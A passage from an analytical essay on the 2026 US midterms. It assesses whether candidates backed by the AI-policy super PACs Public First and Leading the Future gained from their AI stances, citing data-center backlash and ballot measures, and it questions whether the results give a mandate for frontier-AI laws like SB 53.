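Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the performance of its own candidates undermines this claim. If voters had rewarded support for AI safety, Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by Leading the Future. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. The simplest explanation is that it was a very bad year for Republicans, regardless of their views on AI.

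AI mattered to voters in some places. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But Klaassen, Klonick and Smith write that AI was rarely the headline issue. WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties who campaigned on AI talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children using chatbots. Few of them seem to have campaigned on preventing an AI catastrophe.

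The elections are therefore decent evidence that a politician can defy the AI industry and survive, which was less certain when Leading the Future announced its first $100 million. But they offer little evidence of a mandate for laws like SB 53. A new member of Congress who won by campaigning on electricity bills could vote for strict rules for frontier AI, or trade those rules away for a law on data centers or chatbots, without angering many supporters.
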